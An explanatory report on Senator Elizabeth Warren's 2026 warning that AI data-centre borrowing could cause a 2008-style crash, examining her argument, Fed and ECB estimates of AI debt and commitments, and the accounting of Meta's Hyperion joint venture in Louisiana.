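# Senator Warren's warning that AI debt could cause a 2008-style crash

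## What did Senator Warren say, and what was it based on?

On 22 April 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, said that the borrowing behind the AI boom could lead to a financial crisis like the one in 2008. She was speaking in Washington at The Looming AI Crisis, an event organised by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group at Vanderbilt University. Her prepared text is in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026). AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips that run AI models, and were borrowing a growing share of the money. Warren called the parallels with 2008 "striking" and urged Congress to prepare reforms before any crash.

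The crisis Warren was recalling began in the years before 2008, when American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could not repay them. Financial firms bundled the loans and sold claims on them throughout the financial system. When borrowers stopped paying, nobody could tell quickly who held the losses, and credit became scarce even for businesses unconnected to housing. By Warren's count, households lost nearly $20 trillion in wealth, and Congress authorised a $700 billion bailout of Wall Street.

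Warren's standing on the subject dates from the 2008 crisis. Feiner (2026) recalled in *AI failure could trigger the next financial crisis, warns Elizabeth Warren* that she had raised the alarm beforehand, as a Harvard professor, and afterwards led the push for a new regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By April 2026 she was ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, its most senior member from the minority party. She could question witnesses and introduce bills, but not call hearings. When she wanted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify about AI debt that June, she had to ask the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, by letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

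Senator Warren had warned of a 2008-style crash from other causes before she warned about AI debt. CNN's *Warren warns Trump's policies could lead to another economic crash* (2025) reports that in July 2025 she said tariffs, tax cuts and deregulation were making a "toxic stew" that needed only one more push to cause a crash. A sceptic can fairly discount her alarm about AI a little because of that earlier warning, but her claims about AI debt are specific enough to check on their own.

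### Debt, equity and the lenders

The comparison with 2008 depends on how the companies raise their money. A company that raises equity sells shares in itself, and if it fails, the shareholders lose their investment and are owed nothing. Debt can be a loan or a bond, which is debt sold in pieces that investors can trade. Either way, the company must pay interest and repay what it borrowed on set dates, however poor its sales, and it defaults if it misses a payment. The lender then takes the loss, and may have debts of its own. A wave of defaults can therefore bankrupt banks that would survive a steep fall in share prices.

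The companies doing the building include hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and, by most counts, Oracle). They also include neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, usually bought with borrowed money.

Some of their loans come from banks and some from bond investors. Warren put more emphasis on private credit, loans that an investment fund negotiates directly with a borrower, without a bank or a public bond sale. She counts such funds among the "shadow banks", lenders that do some of what banks do but aren't regulated like them. Officials prefer the word "nonbank". She also complained of "shady accounting strategies", and much of that concern is about off-balance-sheet obligations, commitments such as a future lease or a guarantee that a company does not record as debt in its accounts.

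### The argument step by step

Senator Warren's argument has seven steps in the text that the Senate Banking Committee published. Some are facts that anyone can check, some are forecasts, and some are judgements about motive or policy.

1. AI companies are spending far more than AI earns. Warren put the industry's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the annual revenue it would need by 2030 at roughly $2 trillion. The present gap is a matter of fact. The 2030 figure is a forecast, and so is any view on whether revenue will reach it.
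2. Borrowing makes up the difference. This is also a matter of fact, and the amounts are at least partly public. Warren's word "addiction" is a judgement, since a company may borrow heavily because it is in trouble or because lenders are offering good terms.
3. The deals hide who will bear the losses. Warren said that the companies use "convoluted debt structures" and that big banks lend to them both directly and through private credit funds. Such structures exist. Her charge that they "deliberately" obscure the risk is about intent, which is much harder to show.
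4. One big stumble starts a rush to sell. If revenue does not grow "with lightning speed", the companies will be unable to pay their debts, and because outsiders cannot trust the accounts, everyone will try to get out at once. This is a conditional forecast.
5. Banks and savers lose. Retirement accounts shrink, banks cut their lending, and firms far from AI lay people off. This too is a forecast. Warren added that the Trump administration was raising the stakes by loosening bank rules and by trying to bring these investments into retirement accounts. On stage, Feiner reported, she compared the industry to a climber whose rope runs to local banks, insurance funds and pension funds, so that one fall brings everything down.
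6. The companies know the danger and want the public to cover it. Warren said they had already lobbied for federal funding and guarantees. The lobbying is checkable. That they did it because they foresee a crash is an inference.
7. Congress should therefore have its reforms ready beforehand. This is a judgement about policy.

The argument could most easily fail at step 4. In the speech, Warren treated "AI companies" as one group, but a hyperscaler whose AI services lose money for years may still be able to pay its lenders with income from advertising, retail or software. She and three other senators had been more precise in a January letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) also published. They expected neoclouds to fail first, because such firms usually have no other profitable business, and thought the trouble would spread as investors lowered their expectations for the whole sector.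 That version is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether the failure of a few smaller companies would frighten lenders away from the hyperscalers.

Step 7 needs less evidence. Warren argues that lawmakers were "flatfooted" in 2008 and passed mostly modest, complicated reforms. She says the consumer bureau was an exception because its supporters had made the case for it before the crash. The bureau is a single example, and one she knows firsthand. But drafting a law in advance makes sense even if a crash is fairly unlikely, because the effort is very small compared with the damage from a financial crisis. Enacting the law early is harder to justify, because limits on lending have drawbacks whether or not a crash comes.

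Warren gave no date or probability for a crash. Most of her wording was conditional, such as a "possible crash" and a stumble "potentially triggering" losses. She was more definite when she said "I know a bubble when I see one" and spoke of where the losses will fall "when a crash comes". She probably meant that she was sure there was a bubble but not that it would cause a crisis. A bubble, meaning investment that future earnings will not justify, does not always cause one. It can deflate slowly, or ruin shareholders but spare the banks.

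Warren said that AI has "enormous potential" and that she could not say what it would bring. She was not predicting that the technology would disappoint. Even if AI does everything its makers hope, it could arrive too late for them to repay the money they borrowed to build it.

### Where the argument came from

Much of the speech follows a paper that the event's host had published the month before. In *After the AI Crash*, Asad Ramzanali (2026) argued that a fall in AI investment could look more like 2008 than like the dot-com bust of 2000, and that Congress should debate its response in advance. Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and, according to the conservative news outlet Newsmax, was a science policy official in Joe Biden's White House. The $2 trillion figure appears in the paper, which cites the consultants Bain & Company. The paper also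 includes the claim that the AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble. Warren repeated this claim, which Newsmax traced to a note by one analyst, Julien Garran of MacroStrategy Partnership. The speech and the paper are therefore close to being one analysis rather than two independent ones.

Ramzanali starts with what the paper calls a "math problem": companies are investing trillions of dollars based on revenues in the tens of billions. If investors stop expecting a good enough return, or expect it to come too late, they may withhold new money, sell, or insist on lower valuations. Ramzanali describes two possible outcomes.

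In a sectoral bust, most of the harm stays within the AI industry. Hyperscalers halt construction and lay off staff, some neoclouds and building firms that depend on their spending close, and falling technology shares reduce retirement savings. The model for this is the dot-com crash. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs, the Nasdaq share index fell by 80% and took 15 years to regain its peak, and seven in ten 401(k) accounts (the standard American workplace retirement plan) lost at least a fifth of their value. A recession followed, but the banks did not collapse.

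In an economy-wide crash, losses spread beyond the technology industry through lenders. Creditors who have lost heavily on AI lend less to everyone, so businesses in unrelated industries cannot get the money they need to operate. Investment funds and insurers may become insolvent. Households hear the news and spend less, which causes more businesses to fail, and the layoffs reduce spending further.

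Ramzanali fears the worse outcome for two reasons. First, seven technology companies make up 35% of the US stock market, and a bust on the dot-com scale could wipe out more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Second, the financing increasingly runs through private credit, indebted neoclouds and separate legal entities that borrow so that a hyperscaler does not have to. Meta's data centre in Louisiana is the best-known case. Much of the money in private credit belongs to people with pensions, life insurance and 401(k) accounts.

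These reasons support different conclusions. Size alone would cause a worse version of the 2000 crash, in which shareholders lose enormous sums and cut their spending. A 2008-style crash would also require heavy losses among lenders, and the paper's evidence is weakest on that point. Ramzanali told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that even someone following the subject closely could only guess how much data-centre finance comes from private credit. That uncertainty is a good reason to demand disclosure, but it is not evidence that the amount is large.

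Ramzanali is also more tentative than the paper's title suggests. The project began as a question about what Congress should do if a crash came, and at that point Ramzanali was not convinced that there was a bubble. The research changed that, but in the interview with Hendrix, Ramzanali still called a crash only "totally plausible" and said the assumption most likely to be wrong was how fast businesses take up AI and pay for it. Ramzanali draws the same lesson from 2008 as Warren, and bases it partly on Warren's career. Ramzanali says the consumer bureau was created in part because "then Professor Warren" had argued for such an agency in a journal article before the crisis.

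Warren had already made most of the argument in a letter to the government on 22 January 2026. She and her fellow Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith addressed it to Bessent as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US financial regulators that watches for risks to the whole system. According to the Senate Banking Committee's text of the letter, they asked for a formal investigation of AI debt, in which the Treasury's Office of Financial Research would compel lenders to hand over data, and for confirmation by 13 February. The Treasury had not given that confirmation by June, Warren's side said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026).

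### How people responded

Warren shared the event with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, who spoke instead about her draft legislation for a single national AI rulebook that would protect children, creators and communities, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Elizabeth Warren, Marsha Blackburn Headline VPA Bipartisan Event*. Newsmax pointed out that Warren's speech had no legislative force and that the Republican majorities in Congress had shown no interest in new financial regulation. PC Gamer's *I know a bubble when I see one* predicted that critics would dismiss the warning as fear-mongering, but said she was plainly right about how much money was at risk.

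The administration's view had started to emerge before the speech. Two weeks after the January letter, Bessent told the Senate Banking Committee that FSOC should encourage the private sector to reduce risks "before recommending additional regulation", as IANS's *AI emerges as new risk for US financial system* reported. The AI risk he described was its use by hostile governments and criminals. FSOC had an AI working group by then, and FSOC's annual report recommended that agencies use the group to find "regulatory impediments" to banks adopting AI, according to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for ‘robust’ use of AI in banking*. Warren was instead asking what happens to the banks if the companies that make AI cannot repay their loans.

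Some Treasury officials were considering a question closer to Warren's. In July, PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026) described a draft department report that warned of extensive risks to the economy if the AI market repeats the dot-com bubble. Yet in October Bessent dismissed the idea of "systemic" risks from the AI boom, wrote Ruberry (2026) in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*. He was speaking at a private gathering of hedge fund investors, according to Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering*. The two positions are in tension but do not flatly contradict each other, because someone can expect a painful bust like that of 2000 and still doubt that it would bring down the financial system. Ramzanali had drawn the same distinction in March.

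The industry had a chance to answer Warren on 11 June, when the Banking Committee held a hearing on AI. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026), Scott, the chairman, presented the hearing as being about innovation, lower costs for families and staying ahead of China. Warren repeated her warning of a "2008-style crash" and asked each of the four witnesses whether they would support a federal bailout of AI companies. The committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) records their replies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, said no. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said "Goodness no." David Feith, a former Trump administration official, talked instead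 about existing funds for chip manufacturing. Mr Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, the industry's trade association, said he had not seen any particular proposal and would be happy to "take it back". The answers reveal little about whether the witnesses expected a crash, because someone can oppose a bailout and also think that nobody will need one.

On the same day, Warren and Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act. The bill would order the Office of Financial Research to collect data from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others on what they stand to lose on AI companies, and would have FSOC publish the findings. The senators had asked Bessent in January to do roughly the same thing voluntarily. Ramzanali endorsed the bill in the Senate Banking Committee's announcement, saying of the financing behind the boom that "we don't know enough about it."

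## How much has the AI industry borrowed, and from whom?

In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the US Federal Reserve published its first close study of how companies are paying for data centres. The study supports the second step of Warren's argument, that AI companies are borrowing to cover the gap between what they earn and what they spend, and are doing so far more heavily than three years ago. Several news outlets have since cited a figure of more than $3 trillion from the study as AI debt, but it is not debt in the ordinary sense. How closely the boom resembles 2008 depends a good deal on which of the Fed's figures one uses.

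*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main figures. Richter (2026) quotes at length from the speech in which Michael Barr, a Fed governor, explained them on 16 November. The Fed uses "advanced computing" to mean AI data centres and the equipment in them.

| What the Fed measured | Amount | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| New borrowing for advanced computing, 2026 to October | over $680 billion | money raised during a period |
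| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | over $1.1 trillion | money still owed |
| Balance-sheet debt of the seven largest companies | about $800 billion by the end of 2026 | money still owed, whatever it paid for |
| The same seven companies' leases not yet begun | over $1 trillion | future payments |
| The same seven companies' guarantees and contract commitments | over $2 trillion | future payments, some due only if a deal goes wrong |

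### New borrowing and debt outstanding

Companies borrowed $130 billion for advanced computing in 2023 and $680 billion in 2026 by October. The 2026 total is about five times as large, and because it covers at most ten months, the monthly pace had risen more than sixfold. Lichtenberg reports that such borrowing made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Investment-grade debt is debt that credit rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

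Other counts also show AI borrowing rising, but their totals differ. The bank Morgan Stanley counted $236 billion of AI-related debt issued worldwide by 31 May, four times as much as in the same months of 2025, and forecast nearly $570 billion for the year, according to International Finance's *AI-related debt issuance up for massive surge in 2026, says Morgan Stanley* (2026). The Fed's count had passed that forecast by October. Some of the difference may be real growth, and some probably comes from a broader definition of AI debt.

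The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system, counted only hyperscalers. In October it said they accounted for 10% of all investment-grade bonds issued worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. This share is lower than the Fed's 31% because the IMF counted fewer borrowers and compared their bonds with a bigger market.

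These figures measure new borrowing, which differs from what the companies still owe because some new bonds replace old ones. The Fed estimated that public debt for advanced computing, meaning debt that investors can buy on the open market, had reached more than $1.1 trillion. Barr expected the balance-sheet debt of five hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and two chip designers (Broadcom and Nvidia) to pass $800 billion before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts their debt above that level by the middle of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Barr's wording. The $800 billion includes money that the seven borrowed before the AI boom, while the $1.1 trillion includes borrowing by smaller companies. The two sums overlap, probably by a lot, so adding them would count many bonds twice.

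The Fed compared the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) and borrowing since 2020 with those of the telecoms companies that laid broadband cable from 1995 onwards. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*, Barr said that the hyperscalers had not yet overtaken the telecoms companies but "may do so soon". Matching them would not by itself make the AI boom look like 2008, because the telecoms bust was part of the dot-com crash, which the banks survived. Barr takes the risks seriously, but he was calmer than Warren about the size of the debt, referring to "the still-limited amount of debt backing the current boom". He was more concerned about investors who have borrowed to buy shares than about direct losses on that debt.

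### The $3 trillion of commitments

The seven companies also have large off-balance-sheet obligations. They have signed more than $1 trillion of leases on data centres and equipment that are not ready for use. They have made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, including some guarantees but mostly purchase contracts. Many of these contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the buyer owes the money whether or not it takes the goods. Barr put the "potential maximum nominal value" of all these obligations at more than $3 trillion. This is an upper limit at face value, so the companies may end up paying less.

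"Nominal" means that a dollar due in 15 years counts for as much as a dollar due tomorrow. Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, with the first payment due in a year's time. The nominal total is $15 billion. But a company that can earn or borrow at 6% needs less than $1 billion today to cover a payment of $1 billion in the future. It needs $1 billion ÷ 1.06 for a payment due in one year, $1 billion ÷ 1.06² for a payment due in two years, and so on. All 15 payments together have a present value of

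$1 billion × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $9.7 billion.

Now suppose a second company borrows $9.7 billion at 6% and repays it in 15 equal yearly instalments. It will also pay $1 billion a year, or $15 billion in all, but its accounts will show a debt of $9.7 billion because future interest is not counted as debt. Counting the lease as $15 billion and the loan as $9.7 billion makes the first company's debt look more than 50% larger than the second's, even though both owe the same payments on the same dates.

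The Fed warned that its figures for commitments are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, but people have combined them anyway. In *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026), the Irish Times added the $800 billion to the $3 trillion and described the total as "invested", although the companies have not yet paid most of it. In *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, Schroeder (2026) counted debt in the $3 trillion, whereas Barr left it out.

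The discount depends on when each payment falls due, so nobody can correct for this by simply cutting the $3 trillion by a third. The National Law Review's *Big Tech's AI Commitments* points out that, in a similar $3 trillion estimate by *The Wall Street Journal*, some commitments fall due within a year or two and others run for decades. An order for chips to be delivered next spring needs almost no discounting. Some contracts also let the buyer cancel, so part of the money may never be due.

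"Maximum" applies most clearly to the guarantees. A company that guarantees someone else's lease pays only if the tenant defaults, and one that gives a residual value guarantee pays only if a data centre is worth less than an agreed sum. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' own filings and reached $3.18 trillion as of about the end of June. Leases not yet begun made up $1.14 trillion of this and purchase contracts $1.93 trillion. Guarantees and similar promises to support other companies made up only $115 billion, or about 4%, even with each counted at the most it could cost.

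The caveat about a maximum reduces the total less than one might expect, because most of the money is for things the companies have ordered for themselves. Microsoft has $329 billion of leases yet to start, Nvidia has $279 billion of contracts for supplies and manufacturing capacity, and Alphabet has $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content. Unless they can cancel, they will owe that money even if demand for AI disappoints. But they will get chips, electricity and buildings in return. Alphabet's total also includes content, which suggests that not all of it is for AI.

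Another reason not to add commitments to debt, or to forecasts of debt, is that companies borrow to pay for some of their orders. If Alphabet orders chips this year and sells bonds next year to pay for them, the order drops out of its commitments and the bonds are added to its debt. Adding today's orders to the borrowing expected over the next few years therefore counts some of the same chips twice.

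The European Central Bank (ECB) reached a higher total than the Fed. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* reports that the bank found $4.5 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, nearly four times what it found in 2025. The ECB's list has the same seven companies plus Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Alphabet, which may lease data centres to supply it. The total could therefore include both Anthropic's commitments to those two companies and their commitments to data centre owners for the same computing power.

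The ECB called such commitments "debt-like in economic terms", which is right for a company whose sales have collapsed, since it must find the cash for them just as it would for debt. Under US accounting rules, a lease goes on the balance sheet only when the asset is available for use, but until then companies disclose it in the notes to their accounts. Cape Fear Advisors used those notes to add up the commitments.

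### Why the borrowing began

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers' existing businesses brought in enough cash to pay for new data centres. The Fed found that this had limited their need to issue debt until 2026, EconoTimes reports. But Eufinger and Sakasai, writing for the business school IESE, found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already issued more than $100 billion of bonds between them in 2025, over three times their average for the previous five years.

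Then, in 2026, free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure) turned negative for most hyperscalers, according to ECB findings reported in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid. A company with negative free cash flow can still be very profitable, because its accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years, while it must pay builders and chip suppliers now. It has to cover the shortfall by running down savings, selling shares or borrowing. By November the hyperscalers had sold more than $200 billion of bonds that year in the US market alone.

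The spending plans suggest that the need to borrow will last. Nine hyperscalers were projected to spend $4.1 trillion on capital projects between 2026 and 2030, according to OECD figures in DevelopmentAid's *OECD: record global borrowing masks growing debt market fragility*. That is about 35% more than all American non-financial companies spent on capital projects in 2025.

The shift also undercut an earlier reassurance. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that equity was funding most of the AI boom, so a fall in share prices need not spread through the financial system. Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader* contrasts that view with the IMF's October 2026 report, in which the fund warned that growing debt could make a downturn worse.

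Warren and her colleagues had seen this coming in January. In the letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, they wrote that AI and technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion on data centres by 2028 and had only $1.4 trillion of their own money to put in. That left a gap of $1.6 trillion. The senators took their estimates from press reports of 2025, and expected the money to come from these sources:

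- $800 billion from private credit funds
- $200 billion from traditional debt such as corporate bonds
- $150 billion from asset-backed securities (tradable claims on the payments from a pool of loans or leases) and similar securities backed by commercial mortgages
- $350 billion from private equity and other sources

The parts add up to $1.5 trillion rather than $1.6 trillion, probably because of rounding. More importantly, not all of the $1.6 trillion gap would be future debt, because part of it would be filled by private equity investors, who buy stakes in companies and projects.

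The hyperscalers' US bond sales in 2026 already exceeded the $200 billion that the senators expected from traditional debt by 2028. The senators correctly predicted heavy borrowing but underestimated how much would come through the bond market. Because bond prices and terms are public, the AI debt is somewhat less hidden than Warren feared. Private credit may still have lent as much as the senators expected, but no official count of those loans exists.

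### Who lends the money

Mutual funds, insurers, pension funds and other bond investors hold the $1.1 trillion of public debt. Through them, many people are exposed to this debt without having chosen to lend to an AI company. Some of the investors are outside the United States. Realtid reports that hyperscalers account for nearly 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run. Many of these bonds are claims on the whole of a very large company, not only its AI business.

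The holders of riskier debt are more exposed. Developers often split the debt they take on to build a data centre into slices, and investors in the riskier slices earn more interest but are repaid after the others. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the Fed, the buyers of these slices are high-yield bond funds (which specialise in companies with weak credit ratings), life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles. A business development company is an American investment fund that lends mainly to smaller firms, and ordinary savers can often buy its shares.

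Private credit funds lend to many of the same developers and to neoclouds. The investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave in 2024. Blue Owl Capital and Meta raised nearly $30 billion, most of it debt, for their joint data centre in Louisiana. Warren's January letter cites both deals. Public pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania had invested in Blue Owl's $7 billion digital infrastructure fund, so some pension money is exposed. The senators did not give the amounts, and it is unclear whether any pensioner could lose much.

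Banks come into almost every part of this. The Fed found that the largest US bank holding companies, the parent companies of the big banks, have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance. The figure includes their dealings with

- large technology firms
- data-centre developers
- special-purpose vehicles (the separate legal entities that borrow for a project)
- private credit vehicles
- utilities involved in financing data centres

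This supports Warren's statement that big banks lend to AI companies both directly and through private credit funds. But the banks would lose far less than $1 trillion in a crash. A loan to Microsoft or to an electricity company with millions of household customers is much safer than a loan to a developer with one tenant. Banks' exposures also commonly include credit lines that borrowers have not used. By June 2026, euro-area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, of which borrowers had not yet drawn €11 billion, according to ECB figures reported in UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The euro-area total is a small fraction of the American figure, although the ECB counted a narrower set of borrowers.

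Adding up every lender's exposure would overstate the AI industry's debt, because some of the money would be counted twice. If a bank lends $1 billion to a private credit fund and the fund lends the money to a neocloud, both the bank and the fund have a $1 billion exposure, but only $1 billion has reached the AI industry. If the neocloud defaults, the fund's investors usually take the first loss, and the bank loses money only after they have lost theirs. One of the main uncertainties in Warren's argument is how well this would protect banks in a crash.

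### What nobody can measure

The largest gap in the Fed's figures is private lending. A company that sells bonds to the public must publish the amount and terms, and traders set a price that anyone can see. A private loan requires neither disclosure nor a public price. The Fed therefore gave a figure for public debt and said that private deals make the full total harder to measure. The $800 billion for private credit in Warren's letter was a projection, so it does not fill this gap.

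In the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report that 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI companies finance and buy from one another, involved about $650 billion of debt. This total can't reliably be added to the Fed's figures either, since both may well include some of the same bonds.

AI debt would be hard to define even if borrowers disclosed everything. When Amazon sells a bond, it adds the proceeds to its other cash and may spend them on chips, warehouses or both. A utility may build a power station that serves both a data centre and the surrounding town. Anyone estimating the total must decide how much of such debt to include, which helps explain why careful institutions get different answers.

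It is even harder to find out who would bear the losses, because the first lender often passes the risk on. The investment company PIMCO turned the debt for Meta's Louisiana project into securities that investors trade among themselves, according to the January letter. The letter also cites a report that Morgan Stanley was considering a deal to protect itself against defaults on loans to AI infrastructure companies. Such deals typically cover between 5% and 15% of a portfolio. Each transfer may be sensible for the bank that makes it, but it moves the risk to an investor who may not appear in any count of AI lenders. Barr warned that this opacity can make investors sell faster once sentiment worsens, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". His concern is similar to Warren's, although he did not accuse anyone of creating the confusion on purpose.

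The Fed's count of commitments covers only seven large companies and leaves out the smaller borrowers that Warren expects to fail first. Cape Fear Advisors identified six parties to a planned data-centre campus in Ohio, and only Nvidia is among the seven. The count therefore excludes OpenAI's rent and the construction costs of the developer, SB Energy. Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion, which it would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or stopped paying. It signed the guarantee on 17 August, seven weeks after the Fed's chart ends, raising the seven companies' total guarantees from $115 billion to $220 billion.

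## How do the financing deals work, and what do they hide?

Warren's phrases "convoluted debt structures" and "shady accounting strategies" cover three different complaints. The first is complexity, where few people understand a deal even though the companies have published its main terms. The second is secrecy, where companies keep the terms private and outsiders can't work out the risk. The third is fraud, where someone deliberately deceives investors or lenders. The deals that Warren and her colleagues named are complex, and secrecy is a problem in some of them, mostly those involving private lenders. Warren has not shown that any are fraudulent.

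The main example in Senator Warren's January letter was Hyperion, Meta's data-centre project in Louisiana. Hyperion is a good test case because Meta is a public company and must explain the deal in its accounts.

### How Meta's Hyperion deal works

Hyperion is a campus in Richland Parish. The buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion, a sum that seems to leave out the AI chips. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that it would own the campus jointly with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specialises in private credit. The deal works like this:

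1. Meta put land and unfinished buildings into a new joint venture. Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion in cash and took 80% of the venture. Meta kept 20% and received a one-off payment of about $3 billion.
2. Beignet Investor, a holding company that owns part of Blue Owl's stake, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* PIMCO and a few other investors bought them in a private sale.
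3. Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus once it is finished.
4. The rent will go towards repaying the bondholders.
5. Meta can leave after four years, but it may then have to compensate the venture.

Beignet Investor, a special-purpose vehicle, owes the $27.3 billion, and Meta does not. The bonds exceed Blue Owl's 80% share of the building costs ($21.6 billion), probably because bondholders expect interest for several years before any rent comes in. Meta named PIMCO as a buyer of the bonds, whereas the senators described it as the firm that packaged the debt in their letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

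Because of what Meta had promised, investors lent $27.3 billion to a holding company whose only asset is a share of a building site, a loan they would not normally make. The senators call this "credit tenant lease financing", which means the lenders rely much more on the tenant's ability to pay than on the building.

According to Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), the leases start in 2029. Each lasts four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. Rent for the first four years comes to about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. The four-year total is less than half of what the bondholders lent, even before interest. To get all their money back, they need Meta to renew, another tenant or buyer to pay a good price, or Meta to pay under its residual value guarantee.

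The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. The value Meta has promised for the campus starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Suppose, for illustration, that it has fallen to $25 billion when Meta leaves. If the campus is then worth $10 billion, Meta pays the $15 billion difference. If it is worth $25 billion or more, Meta pays nothing. Either way, the venture ends up with at least $25 billion in buildings and cash, which is why the bonds looked safe to investors. Meta has therefore kept much of the risk, usually borne by the owner, that nobody else will want the campus.

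Meta owes the payment only "if certain other conditions are met", and the note in its accounts does not list them.

### What Meta could lose

At the end of March 2026, Meta put its maximum loss on the venture at $45.99 billion. It gave amounts for three of the four parts of that total, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the fourth, its remaining share of the building costs.

| Part of the maximum loss | Amount | When Meta would bear it |
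|---|---|---|
| Meta's stake in the venture | $2.37 billion | if the stake became worthless |
| Remaining share of building costs | about $3.3 billion | as construction continues |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | from 2029, whether or not it needs the space |
| Residual value guarantee | about $28 billion | if it left and the campus was worth nothing |

The maximum loss is much more than the campus will cost to build, and Meta is very unlikely to lose that much. It would have to pay four years' rent without benefiting from the buildings, then leave and find them worthless, with the guarantee still at its opening level. But a loss of $10 billion or $15 billion is quite imaginable if demand for data centres collapses.

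Almost none of this appears on Meta's balance sheet as debt. Meta has not yet recorded the rent as a liability because the leases have not begun. When they begin, it will record a liability for the first four years of rent, and for later years only if it is reasonably certain to renew. It records nothing for the guarantee because it judges that a payment is not probable.

Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) links the spread of such deals to the short life of AI hardware, which lasts four to six years. A company that does not know what equipment it will want in 2033 has a good reason to avoid a 20-year lease. The lenders still want 20 years' worth of security, and the guarantee gives them some of it. A short lease with a guarantee therefore serves a business purpose as well as keeping debt out of sight. Meta may be preparing another such deal. In March 2026 it approved a plan to transfer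 $1.48 billion of data-centre assets, mostly land and unfinished buildings, to a third party for joint development.

### Why the debt stays off Meta's books

The joint venture is a variable interest entity, an accounting term for an entity controlled through contracts rather than votes. *Beyond the hype* (deepquarry and McKenna, 2026) sets out when a company must consolidate such an entity, which means adding all the entity's assets and debts to its own accounts. The company must do so if it has the power to direct whatever most affects the entity's finances and also stands to bear losses, or receive benefits, that could be significant.

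Meta's guarantee of up to $28 billion makes it hard to deny that the company could bear significant losses. Its case for not consolidating the venture therefore depends on whether it controls the decisions that most affect the venture's finances. Meta concluded that these are the decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual buildings, and says it does not control them.

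According to deepquarry and McKenna, Jonathan Weil of *The Wall Street Journal* found some of the assumptions behind this implausible. The campus is built to Meta's requirements, and Meta is managing the construction, will look after the property, and will decide whether to renew each lease. If Meta stays for 20 years, nobody will have to remarket the campus until then.

Meta's two judgements are also in some tension. It treats what happens after a tenant leaves as the most important thing about the venture, yet thinks it probably won't have to pay for leaving. Both can be right, because an unlikely event may matter more than all the likely ones, and Meta might leave a campus that has kept its value. But another company's accountants could well have read the same contracts and decided to consolidate the venture.

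Meta reported $58.75 billion of long-term debt at the end of March 2026. Including Beignet Investor's bonds would have increased that by almost half.

### What the auditor's note means

Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), approved the company's 2025 accounts but listed the treatment of Hyperion as a critical audit matter, which means a material issue that required especially difficult judgement. EY wrote that checking Meta's decision was "especially challenging" because it depended heavily on a judgement about which activities matter most.

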